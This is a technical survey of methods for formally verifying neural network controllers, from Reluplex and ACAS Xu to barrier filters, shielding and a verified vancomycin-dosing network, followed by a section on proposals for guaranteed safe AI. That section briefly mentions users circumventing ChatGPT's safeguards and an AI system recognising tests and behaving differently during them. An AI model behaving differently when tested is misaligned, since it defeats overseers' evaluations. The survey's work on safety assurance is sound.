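Li and colleagues say that certified training made the quadrotor model 5 times faster to verify, but they don't give the run times. In the table, the ratio for the six-variable system is about 80, or about 27 if the verifier starts from the original box.

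The certificate V is a neural network only for the pendulum and path tracking. For the quadrotors, V is a quadratic function with a trained matrix, so the certified set is part of an ellipsoid, as in FI-ODE. The experiments therefore do not show that a neural certificate works in six or eight dimensions. The controllers are also small, with 8 units in each hidden layer.

### What a failed verification means

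A counterexample shows that this certificate is wrong, but the controller may still be safe. In the example from Yarbrough and colleagues, an early candidate with eight units failed in 10 of its 16 linear regions, although every trajectory of the system converges. The program uses the failures to train a better candidate.

If the verifier runs out of time, the certificate may be false at a state that nobody has found, or it may be true but too hard to prove with the available bounds. The lidar quadrotor is an example of the second case. α,β-CROWN had not finished after 12 hours when it started from the original box, but it proved the same property of the same networks in 0.8 hours when it started from the training boxes.

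An engineer can respond by training for longer, which may tighten the bounds, or by lowering ρ, which removes the most distant states from the condition but leaves a smaller certified region. Adding margins to the training loss also helps, because verifying a property that barely holds requires very fine splitting. But Shi and colleagues acknowledge that verification may be impossible in practice when the system has too many dimensions. The largest system they tested had eight, and α,β-CROWN examined 2.7 billion boxes for it.

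Software errors are another risk. Wu and colleagues published a neural controller for a simulated aircraft with six state variables. According to Shi and colleagues, Yang and colleagues later found a mistake in the implementation, and the training no longer worked after they fixed it.

### The region around the equilibrium

At the resting point, V and its change are both zero, which leaves no margin for error in bounding the change. Take V(x) = |x| as the two-layer network from before, and let each step move the cart from x to 0.9x. V falls by 0.1|x|, so the certificate is valid. But on a small interval from −s to s, linear bounds give 0.9s as the upper limit for the change in V. Halving the interval halves this limit, so it always stays positive. Splitting exactly at x = 0 would solve the problem here, but a verifier that splits boxes in the middle may never split there.

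Many researchers therefore leave a small region around the equilibrium out of the check. In continuous time, Li and colleagues check the decrease only where V is between a small level c₁ and the outer level c₂. V is then decreasing on the boundary of the inner set, where V is at most c₁, so a trajectory that enters this set cannot leave. With c₁ = 0.01, c₂ = 1 and κ = 0.5 per second, every trajectory from the certified region enters the inner set within ln(100)/0.5, or about 9.2 seconds. The check does not establish what the trajectory does there, so it might settle at the equilibrium or circle around it forever.

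Discrete time needs more care because a state in the excluded region could jump out of it in one step. Ledesma Martin and Pauli exclude a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. They say that this can prove practical stability, meaning that the system ends up near the equilibrium, but not asymptotic stability, which requires it to converge there. Even practical stability requires extra assumptions, including a Lipschitz bound that limits how far the state can jump out of the neighbourhood.

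A numerical tolerance has a similar effect. In a simplified discrete-time example, Li and colleagues use κ = 0.1 and accept the condition if its violation is below 10⁻⁶. V at the next step can then be as large as 0.9V + 10⁻⁶, so the check proves only that V eventually falls to about 10⁻⁵.

Yarbrough and colleagues avoid the exclusion by dividing the space into the network's linear regions. If V is piecewise linear, zero at the origin and positive around it, the origin must be a corner where several regions meet. The division therefore automatically splits the space at the equilibrium, just as the two linear pieces of |x| meet at x = 0.

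The exclusion usually doesn't matter if the goal is only to prove safety. If the inner set is forward invariant and contains no unsafe states, the system stays safe whether or not it comes to rest.

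## How do other formal methods compare?

Bound propagation replaces each uncertain ReLU with a looser approximation and regains precision by splitting. Exact solvers keep the ReLU as it is and analyze its two cases.

### Exact solvers

If a ReLU has input a and output y, then either a ≥ 0 and y = a, or a ≤ 0 and y = 0. The rest of a ReLU network is linear. Linear constraints and one case distinction per ReLU can therefore describe the network, and a solver can use them to search for an input that violates the specification. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the specification holds.

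Mixed-integer programming (MIP) expresses the case distinction with a variable d that must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ a, y ≤ u·d, y ≤ a − l(1 − d),

where l and u are limits on a. Setting d = 1 forces y = a, and setting d = 0 forces y = 0. If the solver lets d take any value in between, the constraints describe the triangle between the ReLU's graph and its upper line, which is also the tightest single-neuron relaxation. Tighter limits l and u shrink the triangle. For smaller networks, Ladner and colleagues report, α,β-CROWN therefore passes its own bounds to a MIP solver.

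The other exact approach extends an SMT solver. Simply trying both cases for n units can take 2ⁿ steps. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, avoid most of this by treating a unit's input and output as separate variables that may temporarily disagree. Take the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and ask whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. The search starts with every variable at zero:

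1. It raises the output to 0.5, which forces the first unit's output up to 0.5.
2. That unit's input is still zero, which contradicts its output, so the search raises the input to 0.5.
3. The input of this unit is x, so x becomes 0.5. The second unit's input becomes −0.5, which agrees with its output of zero.

Reluplex can find an answer without trying cases, because it splits on a ReLU only after repairing that unit five times. When a branch ends in a contradiction, Reluplex also identifies which split caused it. If it was the fifth of eight nested splits, Reluplex can undo the last three at once.

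### Why exact answers can take so long

Katz and colleagues also proved that the underlying problem is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether some input that satisfies given linear constraints produces an output that satisfies other linear constraints. A method that always solved it quickly would also solve every other problem in the class NP quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

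The proof translates logical formulas into networks. A formula in the 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

equals 1 when a clause is satisfied and 0 when it isn't. The network adds up these values for n clauses. It can output n only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula.

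This works if the inputs are 0 or 1, but a network also accepts every value in between. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude those values by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, for a small ε. But x = 0.5 also meets this condition. With every input at 0.5, each clause adds up to 1.5 and counts as satisfied, even if the formula has no solution. Requiring |x − 0.5| to equal 0.5 would work, and two ReLUs can compute the absolute value.

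*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired flaws in both halves of the proof, and the result still holds. It also showed that the problem remains hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive).

One of VNN-COMP's benchmarks with known answers uses the same idea. It encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas as networks, and half of the formulas have a solution.

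NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so we can't infer from it how hard a particular network is to verify. Even two networks that compute the same function can differ in difficulty. If a unit's input a always lies between 1 and 3, its ReLU is stable (always active) and needs no splitting. We could replace the unit's output with 2 + ReLU(a − 2) − ReLU(2 − a), which also equals a but contains two unstable ReLUs. Another VNN-COMP benchmark contains networks that were deliberately made harder in this general way, by making stable units unstable without changing the function.

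### The aircraft networks

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, originally stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Its developers explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and scores five possible pieces of advice, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. Earlier certification had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out an error at an untested input.

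These are some of the results that Katz and colleagues obtained:

| Property | Networks | Result | Time for settled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| In one set of situations with the intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 7.8 hours |
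| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | |
| With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the last advice, the network says "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11.1 hours |

The violation exposed a real difference between the network and the original table, which simulations had also shown. The average depth of nested splits did not exceed 69 for any property, although each network has 300 ReLUs. After splits on about 10% of the units, the bounds often fixed all the others.

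General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. On eight simple questions about two of these networks, with a limit of four hours per question, Reluplex answered all eight. The MIP solver Gurobi answered three, and no general SMT solver answered more than two.

VNN-COMP 2026 still includes 186 ACAS Xu instances but allows only 116 seconds for each. Reluplex needed an average of 2.7 hours per network for the first property in the table. Reluplex's successor, Marabou, began as a complete rewrite, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024). The competition's largest network has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, although size is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify.

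The Reluplex algorithm is exact, meaning sound and complete, but its implementation uses rounded arithmetic for speed. The implementation monitors the accumulated rounding error and corrects it when it grows too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

Among exact solvers for verifying controllers, MIP requires the physical system to be piecewise linear or close to it, while some SMT solvers, such as dReal, accept general nonlinear equations. Li and colleagues argue that both kinds of solver scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors.

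### Splitting a proof at a hidden layer

A useful intermediate statement makes a long proof easier. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath et al., 2019) looks for such statements in the activation patterns of hidden layers. A pattern specifies that certain units are on and certain others are off.

One method runs the network on many inputs and records which units are on. A decision tree then learns which on/off patterns go with a given output. This link is only a guess based on data, so a solver checks whether every input that produces the pattern also gives that output.

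The cart's controller, u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), is a simple case. Consider the pattern in which ReLU(x) is on and ReLU(−x) is off. We can prove separately that

- every position between 0.5 and 1 produces this pattern, and
- this pattern always gives a negative velocity.

Together, the two proofs show that the cart moves left from every position between 0.5 and 1. In a deep network, the first proof involves only the layers up to the one where the pattern occurs, and the second can start from the values at that layer. An engineer can also reuse the second proof for other input regions that lead to the same pattern.

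The split can lose information. If the second proof starts from the hidden layer, it has to hold for every combination of values with the right units on and off, including combinations that the earlier layers never produce. The proof can then fail even though the property is true, unless the engineer adds limits on the values themselves.

Gopinath and colleagues applied their method to a classifier of handwritten digits and to ACAS Xu, using the patterns both to explain predictions and to simplify proofs. In the cart example, the pattern explains the behaviour because "ReLU(x) is on" means "the cart is right of centre". A unit deep inside a large network usually can't be translated this way. The verified pattern is then a sufficient condition for the output, which is useful for a proof, but someone still has to work out what the units respond to. Other inputs may also reach the same output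 through different patterns, so one pattern can explain some of the network's decisions without explaining the whole network.

### Quadratic inequalities and ellipsoids

Another family of methods describes activation functions by quadratic inequalities. Suppose

dx/dt = x − 2y, with y = tanh(x).

Without the control term, x would grow exponentially. For x between −1.9 and 1.9, tanh(x) always lies between x/2 and x, so

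(y − x/2)(x − y) ≥ 0.

The method now forgets about tanh and allows y to be any number that satisfies this inequality. To show that V(x) = x² never increases, it needs x(x − 2y) ≤ 0. This follows from the identity

x(x − 2y) = −(x − 2y)² − 4(y − x/2)(x − y),

because neither term on the right can be positive. Every interval from −c to c with c at most 1.9 is therefore forward invariant. The true limit is about 1.915, beyond which the control is too weak to hold x back.

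The identity holds with the multiplier 4. With several state variables and many units, a computer searches for a matrix P and one multiplier per inequality such that V(x) = xᵀPx never increases. This search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem that requires certain matrices to have no negative eigenvalues. The resulting safe regions, V(x) ≤ c, are ellipsoids like those of FI-ODE. But FI-ODE covers the surface of its ellipsoid with small cubes, while a semidefinite program proves the condition for the whole region at once.

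Quadratic inequalities can also capture relations that linear bounds miss. If m is the larger of x₁ and x₂, then (m − x₁)(m − x₂) = 0. For inputs between −1 and 1, the true maximum of m is 1, but linear bounds gave 2. A semidefinite program that uses this equation and the limits x₁² ≤ 1 and x₂² ≤ 1 gives √2, or about 1.41.

This is tighter but still not exact, so the method is incomplete. The proof in the tanh example has to hold for every activation function between the two lines, including ones that change over time, so it can fail for a safe controller if some other function in that range would make the controller unsafe. The method also needs a lot of computation for large networks. The matrix in the semidefinite program has roughly one row per unit, and the solver has to factorise matrices of this size many times, with computation that grows with the cube of the number of rows. Li and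 colleagues count semidefinite programming among the approaches that scale poorly.

### Proving a contract first

Contract methods handle the physics and the network in separate proofs. An engineer first proves that a system stays safe as long as its controller obeys certain rules, called a control envelope. A verifier then proves that the network obeys them.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v and distance d. It can brake at 5 m/s², and its controller chooses an acceleration a every half second. The car can still stop if d is at least v²/10. The envelope permits any acceleration that leaves this true half a second later:

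d ≥ 0.5v + 0.125a + (v + 0.5a)²/10.

(This assumes that the car is still moving at the end of the half second.) At 10 m/s and 15 m from the obstacle, the car may keep its speed but not accelerate at 2 m/s², which would require 17.35 m. After each decision the car can still stop in time, so the same argument applies to the next decision, and the proof holds for all time. It also covers the motion between decisions, which was difficult to handle with invariance propagation.

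The verifier only has to show that, for every state from which the car can stop, the output of one pass through the network satisfies the inequality.

VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber and colleagues, works in this way. The proof about the physical system uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that interact with differential equations, and the proof assistant KeYmaera X checks it. VerSAILLE derives the network's specification from the envelope, and any network that meets the specification inherits the guarantee for all time. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) describes VerSAILLE as the closest earlier work and reports that Teuber and colleagues demonstrated it on aircraft collision avoidance. Katz and colleagues had suggested a similar combination in 2017, because their proofs did not show that following the networks' advice prevents collisions.

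Sirman and colleagues apply the idea to dosing vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. Their network has 192 hidden units and calculates a dose from the patient's vancomycin concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

In their model, the concentration from a single dose rises to a peak and then falls, and the peak is proportional to the dose. If a dose D peaks at K·D, the condition on the network is

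c + K·D ≤ C_safe,

where c is the current concentration and C_safe is the limit. The proof for all time is by induction on the number of doses. The doses are far enough apart for each one to reach its peak before the next. From then on, the concentration from earlier doses can only fall, so the new dose cannot push the total above C_safe. The proof assistant Rocq checks this argument, while Marabou checks the condition on the network. The exponentials in the drug model appear only in the constant K, so the condition is linear in c and D, as Marabou requires.

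At the boundary, where c = C_safe, the condition allows only a dose of zero, but Marabou can't handle the exact inequalities, and the stricter version requires every dose to be positive. Sirman and colleagues therefore require the dose to be smaller than a tiny ε when c is within 1% of C_safe, and treat such doses as zero.

Their result demonstrates the method but is not a usable medical controller. The training data are synthetic, the drug model is deliberately simple, and the researchers have not evaluated how well the network treats patients. A network that hardly ever gave any drug would also pass. The total in the theorem includes only doses the controller gives, so it leaves out any drug already in the blood at the start. Rocq also accepts Marabou's answer as an assumption instead of checking a proof of it, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the result.

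The main drawback of contract methods is that a person has to find a condition on the network that is strong enough to imply safety and simple enough for a verifier to check. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that not every system has a suitable linear condition.

### Correcting the action after the network

A safety filter, like the fixed one in the spiral experiment, leaves the network unchanged and uses a barrier QP to correct the network's proposed action. BarrierNet is a trainable version of this filter.

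Invariance propagation corrects weights or inputs, but it gives the same result as a filter on the velocity if the output layer is linear and the QP may adjust whole columns of that layer's weights. A change ΔW in these weights changes the velocity by w = ΔW·z, where z is the output of the last hidden layer. The smallest weight change that produces a given w has size ‖w‖/‖z‖. Since z is fixed at any moment, minimising the weight change is the same as minimising ‖w‖, which is what the filter does.

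In the disc example, a filter would also have raised the first velocity component by 0.523. The equivalence holds for any number of specifications, as long as both methods use the same α. It also fits the spiral experiment, where invariance propagation and BarrierNet had the same average error when Xiao and colleagues added both after training, with BarrierNet inside the neural ODE. The filter has only two unknowns in that task, while the weight version has up to 100.

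The methods differ in other cases. Holding the weights constant between two QP solutions produces different motion from holding the velocity constant. Repairs to a hidden layer take effect gradually. When the QP changes an input, the network's sensitivity to that input determines the correction. Suppose safety requires two command rates to rise by a total of 1, and the input affects the first rate ten times as strongly as the second. A filter would raise each rate by 0.5. The smallest sufficient input change would raise the first by about 0.91 and the second by about 0.09, which may not be what the engineer wants.

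A filter needs nothing from the network except its proposed action, so it works the same way for a network of any size and for a controller that isn't a network. It still needs a model of the physical system and a barrier function that the available actions can enforce.

Shielding usually works with a finite model of the system. A program calculates in advance which states allow the system to stay safe forever, and the shield blocks every action that leads to any other state. For example, a cart moves along numbered positions and must not go beyond 5. At each step, the controller changes the cart's speed by −1, 0 or 1, and the cart then moves by the new speed. At position 3 with speed 2, speeding up takes the cart straight to 6. Keeping the same speed takes it to 5, which is within the limit, but it will then reach 6 on the next step even if it slows down. The shield therefore allows only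 slowing down at position 3.

For a finite model, this calculation finds every state from which safety is possible. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Six variables with ten values each give a million states. The guarantee also covers only the finite model, so safety between its states or time steps needs a separate argument.

### Building the limit into the output layer

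Some limits can be built into the network's design. The dosing network of Sirman and colleagues ends in a ReLU, so it cannot output a negative dose. A final layer of the form tanh(a) keeps an action between −1 and 1 whatever the weights are.

A limit that depends on the state is also possible. Suppose the action must satisfy p(x)·u ≥ d(x), and the earlier layers propose û. The last layer can output

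û + ReLU(d − p·û)·p/‖p‖².

This layer applies the smallest-change formula from the disc example, and it satisfies the constraint exactly wherever p is not zero. For the cart at 0.9 with α(h) = h, it reduces a proposed velocity of 0.5 to about 0.11, the largest velocity the barrier inequality allows. Because the layer is present during training, the rest of the network can learn to work with it. Handling several constraints at once usually requires solving an optimisation problem inside the network, as the QP layers in *Opt-ODENet* do.

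Such a layer guarantees that each output satisfies a constraint, but whether the closed loop stays safe depends on the constraint. A limit on each dose doesn't limit the concentration after many doses, but a barrier inequality can keep the cart on its track, under the same assumptions as a safety filter.

### Certificates with a stated failure chance

Probabilistic methods aim to show that a controller rarely fails, rather than that it never does. In the simplest version, an engineer tests a finished controller in N independent random situations. If its true failure rate were above ε, the chance of passing every test would be less than (1 − ε)^N. If the controller passes 1,000 tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.3%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would require about 3 million tests without a failure.

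This calculation is invalid if training used the same situations, because the controller may fit those cases especially well. The scenario approach corrects for this by counting how many samples determine the result. Suppose an engineer chooses the smallest interval that contains 1,000 random measurements. Only the smallest and largest measurements determine that interval. With 95% confidence, at most 0.47% of future measurements will fall outside it. If ten samples determined the result instead of two, the limit would be about 1.6%.

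The older form of this approach uses the number of adjustable parameters as an upper limit on the number of important samples. This limit is useless for a network with more parameters than samples. The "wait-and-judge" form counts the important samples after the optimisation, but gives a slightly weaker bound.

Yang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Neural ODE with Learning-Based Barrier Function*, apply the wait-and-judge approach to neural ODEs. They train the model with barrier functions and report that this makes it more robust to adversarial attacks. They also give what they describe as the first guarantee that this robustness generalises to new data. But their task is classification, so the guarantee doesn't cover a network that controls a physical system.

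Two tools in VNN-COMP 2026, NNV and n2v, also offer probabilistic verification through conformal prediction, which calculates an error score for each of a set of random examples. With 99 examples, there is at least a 99% chance that a new example from the same source will score no higher than the highest of the 99 scores. NNV's developers say that this method scales better to large networks than their set-based methods.

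These certificates depend on future conditions resembling the samples. A different road, patient group or opponent can make the failure rate much higher. Even a low failure rate can make a failure likely over many runs. A system that fails independently in 0.3% of its runs has about a 95% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 runs.

### The methods side by side

In the table, a guarantee for "all time" always assumes that the model of the physical system is correct.

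| Method | What it certifies | Time horizon | Knowledge of the system | Complete? | Demonstrated scale | Run-time cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance propagation | Network and QP together | All time, if the QP always has a solution and the steps are short enough | None beyond the network if it is the model; otherwise equations of motion | Not a verifier | Hidden layers of up to 512 units | One QP per step |
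| Bound propagation, network alone | Limits on a fixed network's output | One pass | None | For ReLU networks, if it splits every uncertain unit and solves each case exactly | Competition networks of up to 138 million parameters | None |
| Bound propagation, closed loop | An invariant set, a certificate or a sequence of reachable sets | All time for invariant sets; otherwise a fixed limit | Equations of motion | Usually not | 8 state variables with a Lyapunov function; 56 in a line of vehicles | None |
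| SMT and MIP | A property of a fixed network | One pass, unless the encoding includes the physics | None for one pass | Yes, for ReLU networks and linear properties | 300 ReLUs per network in 2017 | None |
| Hidden-layer patterns | An output property for all inputs with a given pattern | One pass | None | No | ACAS Xu and a digit classifier | None |
| Quadratic constraints | An ellipsoidal invariant set | All time | Equations of motion in a suitable form | No | Mostly small networks | None |
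| Contracts | A network that obeys a proven control envelope | All time | Equations of motion and a proof about them | Depends on the verifier and the envelope | Aircraft collision avoidance; a dosing network with 192 hidden units | None |
| Safety filters and BarrierNet | The corrected action | All time, under the same conditions as invariance propagation | Equations of motion and a barrier function | Not a verifier | Any size of network for a plain filter | One QP per step, often with few unknowns |
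| Shielding | The permitted actions in a finite model | All time in that model | A finite model | Yes, for that model | Limited by the number of states | Looking up the permitted actions |
| Output layers with hard constraints | Each output | One pass; all time if the constraint enforces invariance | None for fixed limits; otherwise equations of motion | Not a verifier | Any size of network for simple limits | A formula or a QP |
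| Probabilistic certificates | A limit on the failure rate | The length of the sampled runs | Random samples from the conditions of use | No | Limited mainly by the number of samples | None |

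## What stays outside every such proof?

All the guarantees in the comparison assume that the model of the system is correct. A verifier can't check this assumption, because it receives only the model and not the real system. The real system may move differently, the controller may receive camera images instead of the state, and the computer rounds its numbers. The specification can also be wrong.

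### When a disturbance exceeds its bound

Engineers rarely know the equations of motion exactly, so they add an unknown disturbance w and prove safety for every w up to some limit. In the earlier example, the controller u = −x kept the cart between −1 and 1 in any wind of up to 0.2.

A disturbance beyond the limit ends the guarantee but doesn't always cause a violation. This controller can withstand more than the limit because it pushes inwards at speed 1 at the end of the track, so only a wind stronger than 1 can move the cart out. A steady wind of 1.5 carries a cart from the centre off the track in about 1.1 seconds, but if that wind lasts only half a second, the cart gets as far as 0.59 and then returns.

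With a barrier function we can also calculate how bad a violation can get. Suppose the controller enforces dh/dt + kh ≥ 0 for the model, and an unmodelled disturbance lowers the true dh/dt by at most d. Then the true motion satisfies dh/dt + kh ≥ −d, and multiplying by e^(kt) and integrating gives

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−kt) − (d/k)·(1 − e^(−kt)).

If the system starts in the safe set and the controller also enforces the inequality outside that set, h never falls below −d/k.

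For example, suppose the cart moves to the right as fast as α(h) = kh allows, and an unmodelled wind adds 0.1 to its velocity. The cart stops at about 1.105 with k = 1, and at about 1.01 with k = 10. A larger k reduces the overshoot, but the earlier proof for sampled controllers then requires shorter time steps. A cart that has run off a real track can't drive back, so the engineer should place the limits in h some distance inside the track's physical ends.

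The limit on w usually comes from measurements, so like a probabilistic certificate it leaves some chance that a later gust will be stronger.

Many published proofs allow for no disturbance. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, study a taxiing aircraft and a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. Their framework includes a disturbance at every time step, but they set it to zero in both cases. In their model, the car slows at 7.93 m/s² under full braking, so it needs about 25 m to stop from 20 m/s. If a wet road reduced the deceleration by a fifth, the car would need about 31.5 m, and the proof would not cover that longer stop.

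### Controllers that see images

A sensor error can act like a disturbance. If the cart's sensor is wrong by e, the controller applies u = −(x + e), which has the same effect as a wind of −e. The proof for wind then covers sensor error too, as long as the largest possible error is known.

Nobody knows the worst-case error for a camera. In the braking study, the perception networks' distance estimates are off by an average of 0.17 to 0.38 m on images they were not trained on, but an average doesn't bound the largest error.

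A verifier could instead start from the images, but it would need a description of which images are possible in each state. Even a small greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 1,024 numbers. If the verifier lets each number vary independently, it includes images that no camera would produce, and the bounds become too loose. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) adds that it is hard even to define a safety property in terms of pixels.

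Researchers therefore replace the camera with a model that turns a state into an image:

- *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a network that draws exactly one image for each state. This is easier to analyse, but it leaves out changes in light or weather.
- *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) divides the scene into objects and bounds each pixel as the objects move. It covers three standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart.
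- Akinwande and colleagues train a network that receives the state and a few physical quantities, such as lighting, each with a permitted range. The possible images in a state are all those that the network can draw within these ranges.

The last approach lets a verifier analyse the camera model, the perception network, the controller and the car's motion together. Akinwande and colleagues divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and tried to prove or disprove safety in each. They also applied their verifier to an older camera model, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which draws its variation from random numbers with no physical meaning. In the table, similarity compares the model's images with real outputs of the driving simulator, and identical images would score 1:

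| Camera model | Verifier | Similarity | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | Earlier method | 0.449 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, greyscale | New method | 0.449 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New model, colour | New method | 0.823 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

By the study's figures, even full braking could not stop the car in time from about 32% of the starting states, so most of the unsafe cells are not evidence of a fault in the network.

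Even for this system, which has only two state variables, the only complete result is for the less faithful camera model. For the colour version, the verifier had not yet analysed 1,822 of the undecided cells, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total. They also used a simpler perception network for that version than the original benchmark does. The original network judges distances more than twice as accurately, but the verifier proved only 10 cells with it in about 10 GPU-hours, compared with 120 for the simpler one.

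The camera models were trained on simulated images, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the models to the camera they replace. Training on real images would help, because engineers could then use further samples to estimate how often the model and the camera disagree by more than a given amount. But relying on that estimate would make the whole guarantee statistical.

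### Rounded numbers

Verifiers usually prove properties of a network that computes with exact real numbers, but computers round after almost every operation. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of the activation function x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases in exact arithmetic. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x.

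Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions, which can change with the hardware, the software library or the number of inputs processed together. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a verifier can be sound for the exact network and unsound for the deployed one. They tested well-known verifiers on networks they designed to exploit this difference, and every verifier wrongly certified some of them.

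They offer no general solution. Bound propagation would be sound if it followed the deployed network's order of operations, precision and rounding, but the deployment would have to be deterministic and the verifier would need every detail of it.

The results for ordinary networks are more reassuring. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for false certificates in three normally trained image classifiers. He found none for real test images at the perturbation sizes researchers usually test. False certificates existed only for perturbations of about two millionths or less. When he altered the weights to make rounding errors much larger, between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates for ordinary images were false.

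Murray addresses this by bounding how far the rounded outputs can be from the exact ones and requiring the network to pass by at least that margin. This stricter requirement eliminated few certificates on every dataset except CIFAR-10. He checked the theory in Rocq, but the program that issues the certificates is a separate, unverified implementation.

General software verifiers, which already handle rounding, can also check the network's actual code. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 programs, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, a verifier gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, and left the rest unsettled.

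For a small, honestly trained controller, rounding is probably the least serious of these gaps. The hexagon in the earlier example remained invariant under an unknown force of up to 1, while rounding in 32-bit arithmetic would change that controller's output by less than a millionth. Rounding matters more if a property holds with no margin, or if the network comes from someone the engineer doesn't trust.

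### What the specification leaves out

A proof can be correct and still concern the wrong property. The barrier function for overtaking keeps a car out of a disc around one other car, but it has no term for a cyclist or the edge of the road. Such a specification also usually permits doing nothing, since a car parked far from any obstacle satisfies it.

Engineers can add the missing terms for a cart or a car because they know which variables matter. For an assistant that writes software or gives advice, nobody can yet list the variables in x, so nobody can write a function h that is negative exactly when the assistant does harm.

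### One complete case: a drug controller

The vancomycin study of June 2026 covers every step from a network to a guarantee for all time, so it shows which parts of the argument are proved and which are assumed. Sirman and colleagues write the condition on the network once, in a specification language called Vehicle, which translates it into queries for Marabou and a statement that Rocq can use.

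| Statement | Who or what establishes it |
|---|---|
| For every permitted patient, each dose satisfies c + K·D ≤ C_safe | Marabou |
| The constants of the drug model are positive, and the absorption and elimination rates differ | Vehicle |
| If every dose satisfies the condition, the total from those doses never exceeds C_safe | Rocq |
| Marabou's answers and Vehicle's translation are correct | Assumed |
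| The patient's body follows the drug model, with known and constant rates | Assumed |
| The controller knows the concentration exactly | Assumed |
| The doses cure the infection | Nobody claims this |

A permitted patient is 18 to 89 years old, weighs 50 to 100 kg, and has a temperature and white blood cell count within fixed ranges. The model treats the body as a single volume of fluid that absorbs each oral dose at one constant rate and eliminates it at another. In practice, doctors give vancomycin through a vein to treat severe infections, because the gut absorbs very little of it.

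Errors in these assumptions directly cause errors in the predicted concentration. The peak after a dose is inversely proportional to the volume of fluid. If the real volume is 20% smaller than assumed, the peak is 25% higher, so a dose that should bring the concentration to a limit of 20 could bring it to 25. If a blood test shows 16.2 when the true value is 18, the controller may add up to 3.8, which could bring the total close to 21.8.

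The elimination rate depends on how well the kidneys work. If the drug damages them, the rate falls during the treatment, but the model keeps it constant.

An engineer could run the check with the smallest plausible volume and the slowest plausible elimination. The controller would then have to give lower doses, and Sirman and colleagues point out that too little vancomycin can make the treatment fail.

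### The proposal to extend guarantees to general AI

Some researchers want similar guarantees for far more capable systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that such a system should have a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, and the verifier shows that these effects meet the specification. For the cart, the three parts are the equation of motion, the condition h(x) ≥ 0 and a program such as α,β-CROWN.

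Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that tests are not enough to show that a system is safe. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Relying on tests also means assuming that future inputs will resemble the test inputs. This assumption fails if people change their behaviour in response to the system, or if the system can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later helped to reduce the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

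Their definition allows the guarantee to be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of this limit that improves with more computation. They require the world model to include every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate what could happen.

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who both co-wrote the paper, had made stronger claims a year earlier in a paper where they called provable safety the only path to controllable general AI. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the speaker, who supports the approach, proposes banning general AI without quantitative safety bounds, just as the law bans selling drugs without such bounds. The comparison supports statistical bounds better than proofs, because drug approval rests on clinical trials. The speaker also describes a way to avoid verifying a network directly.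 A program extracts the algorithm that a small network has learned, rewrites it as ordinary code and proves the code correct. The example so far is a network that adds numbers.

### The critics' case

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Its main example is the Mars rover Perseverance. Engineers formally verified that the landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land. One analysis cited in the essay attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.

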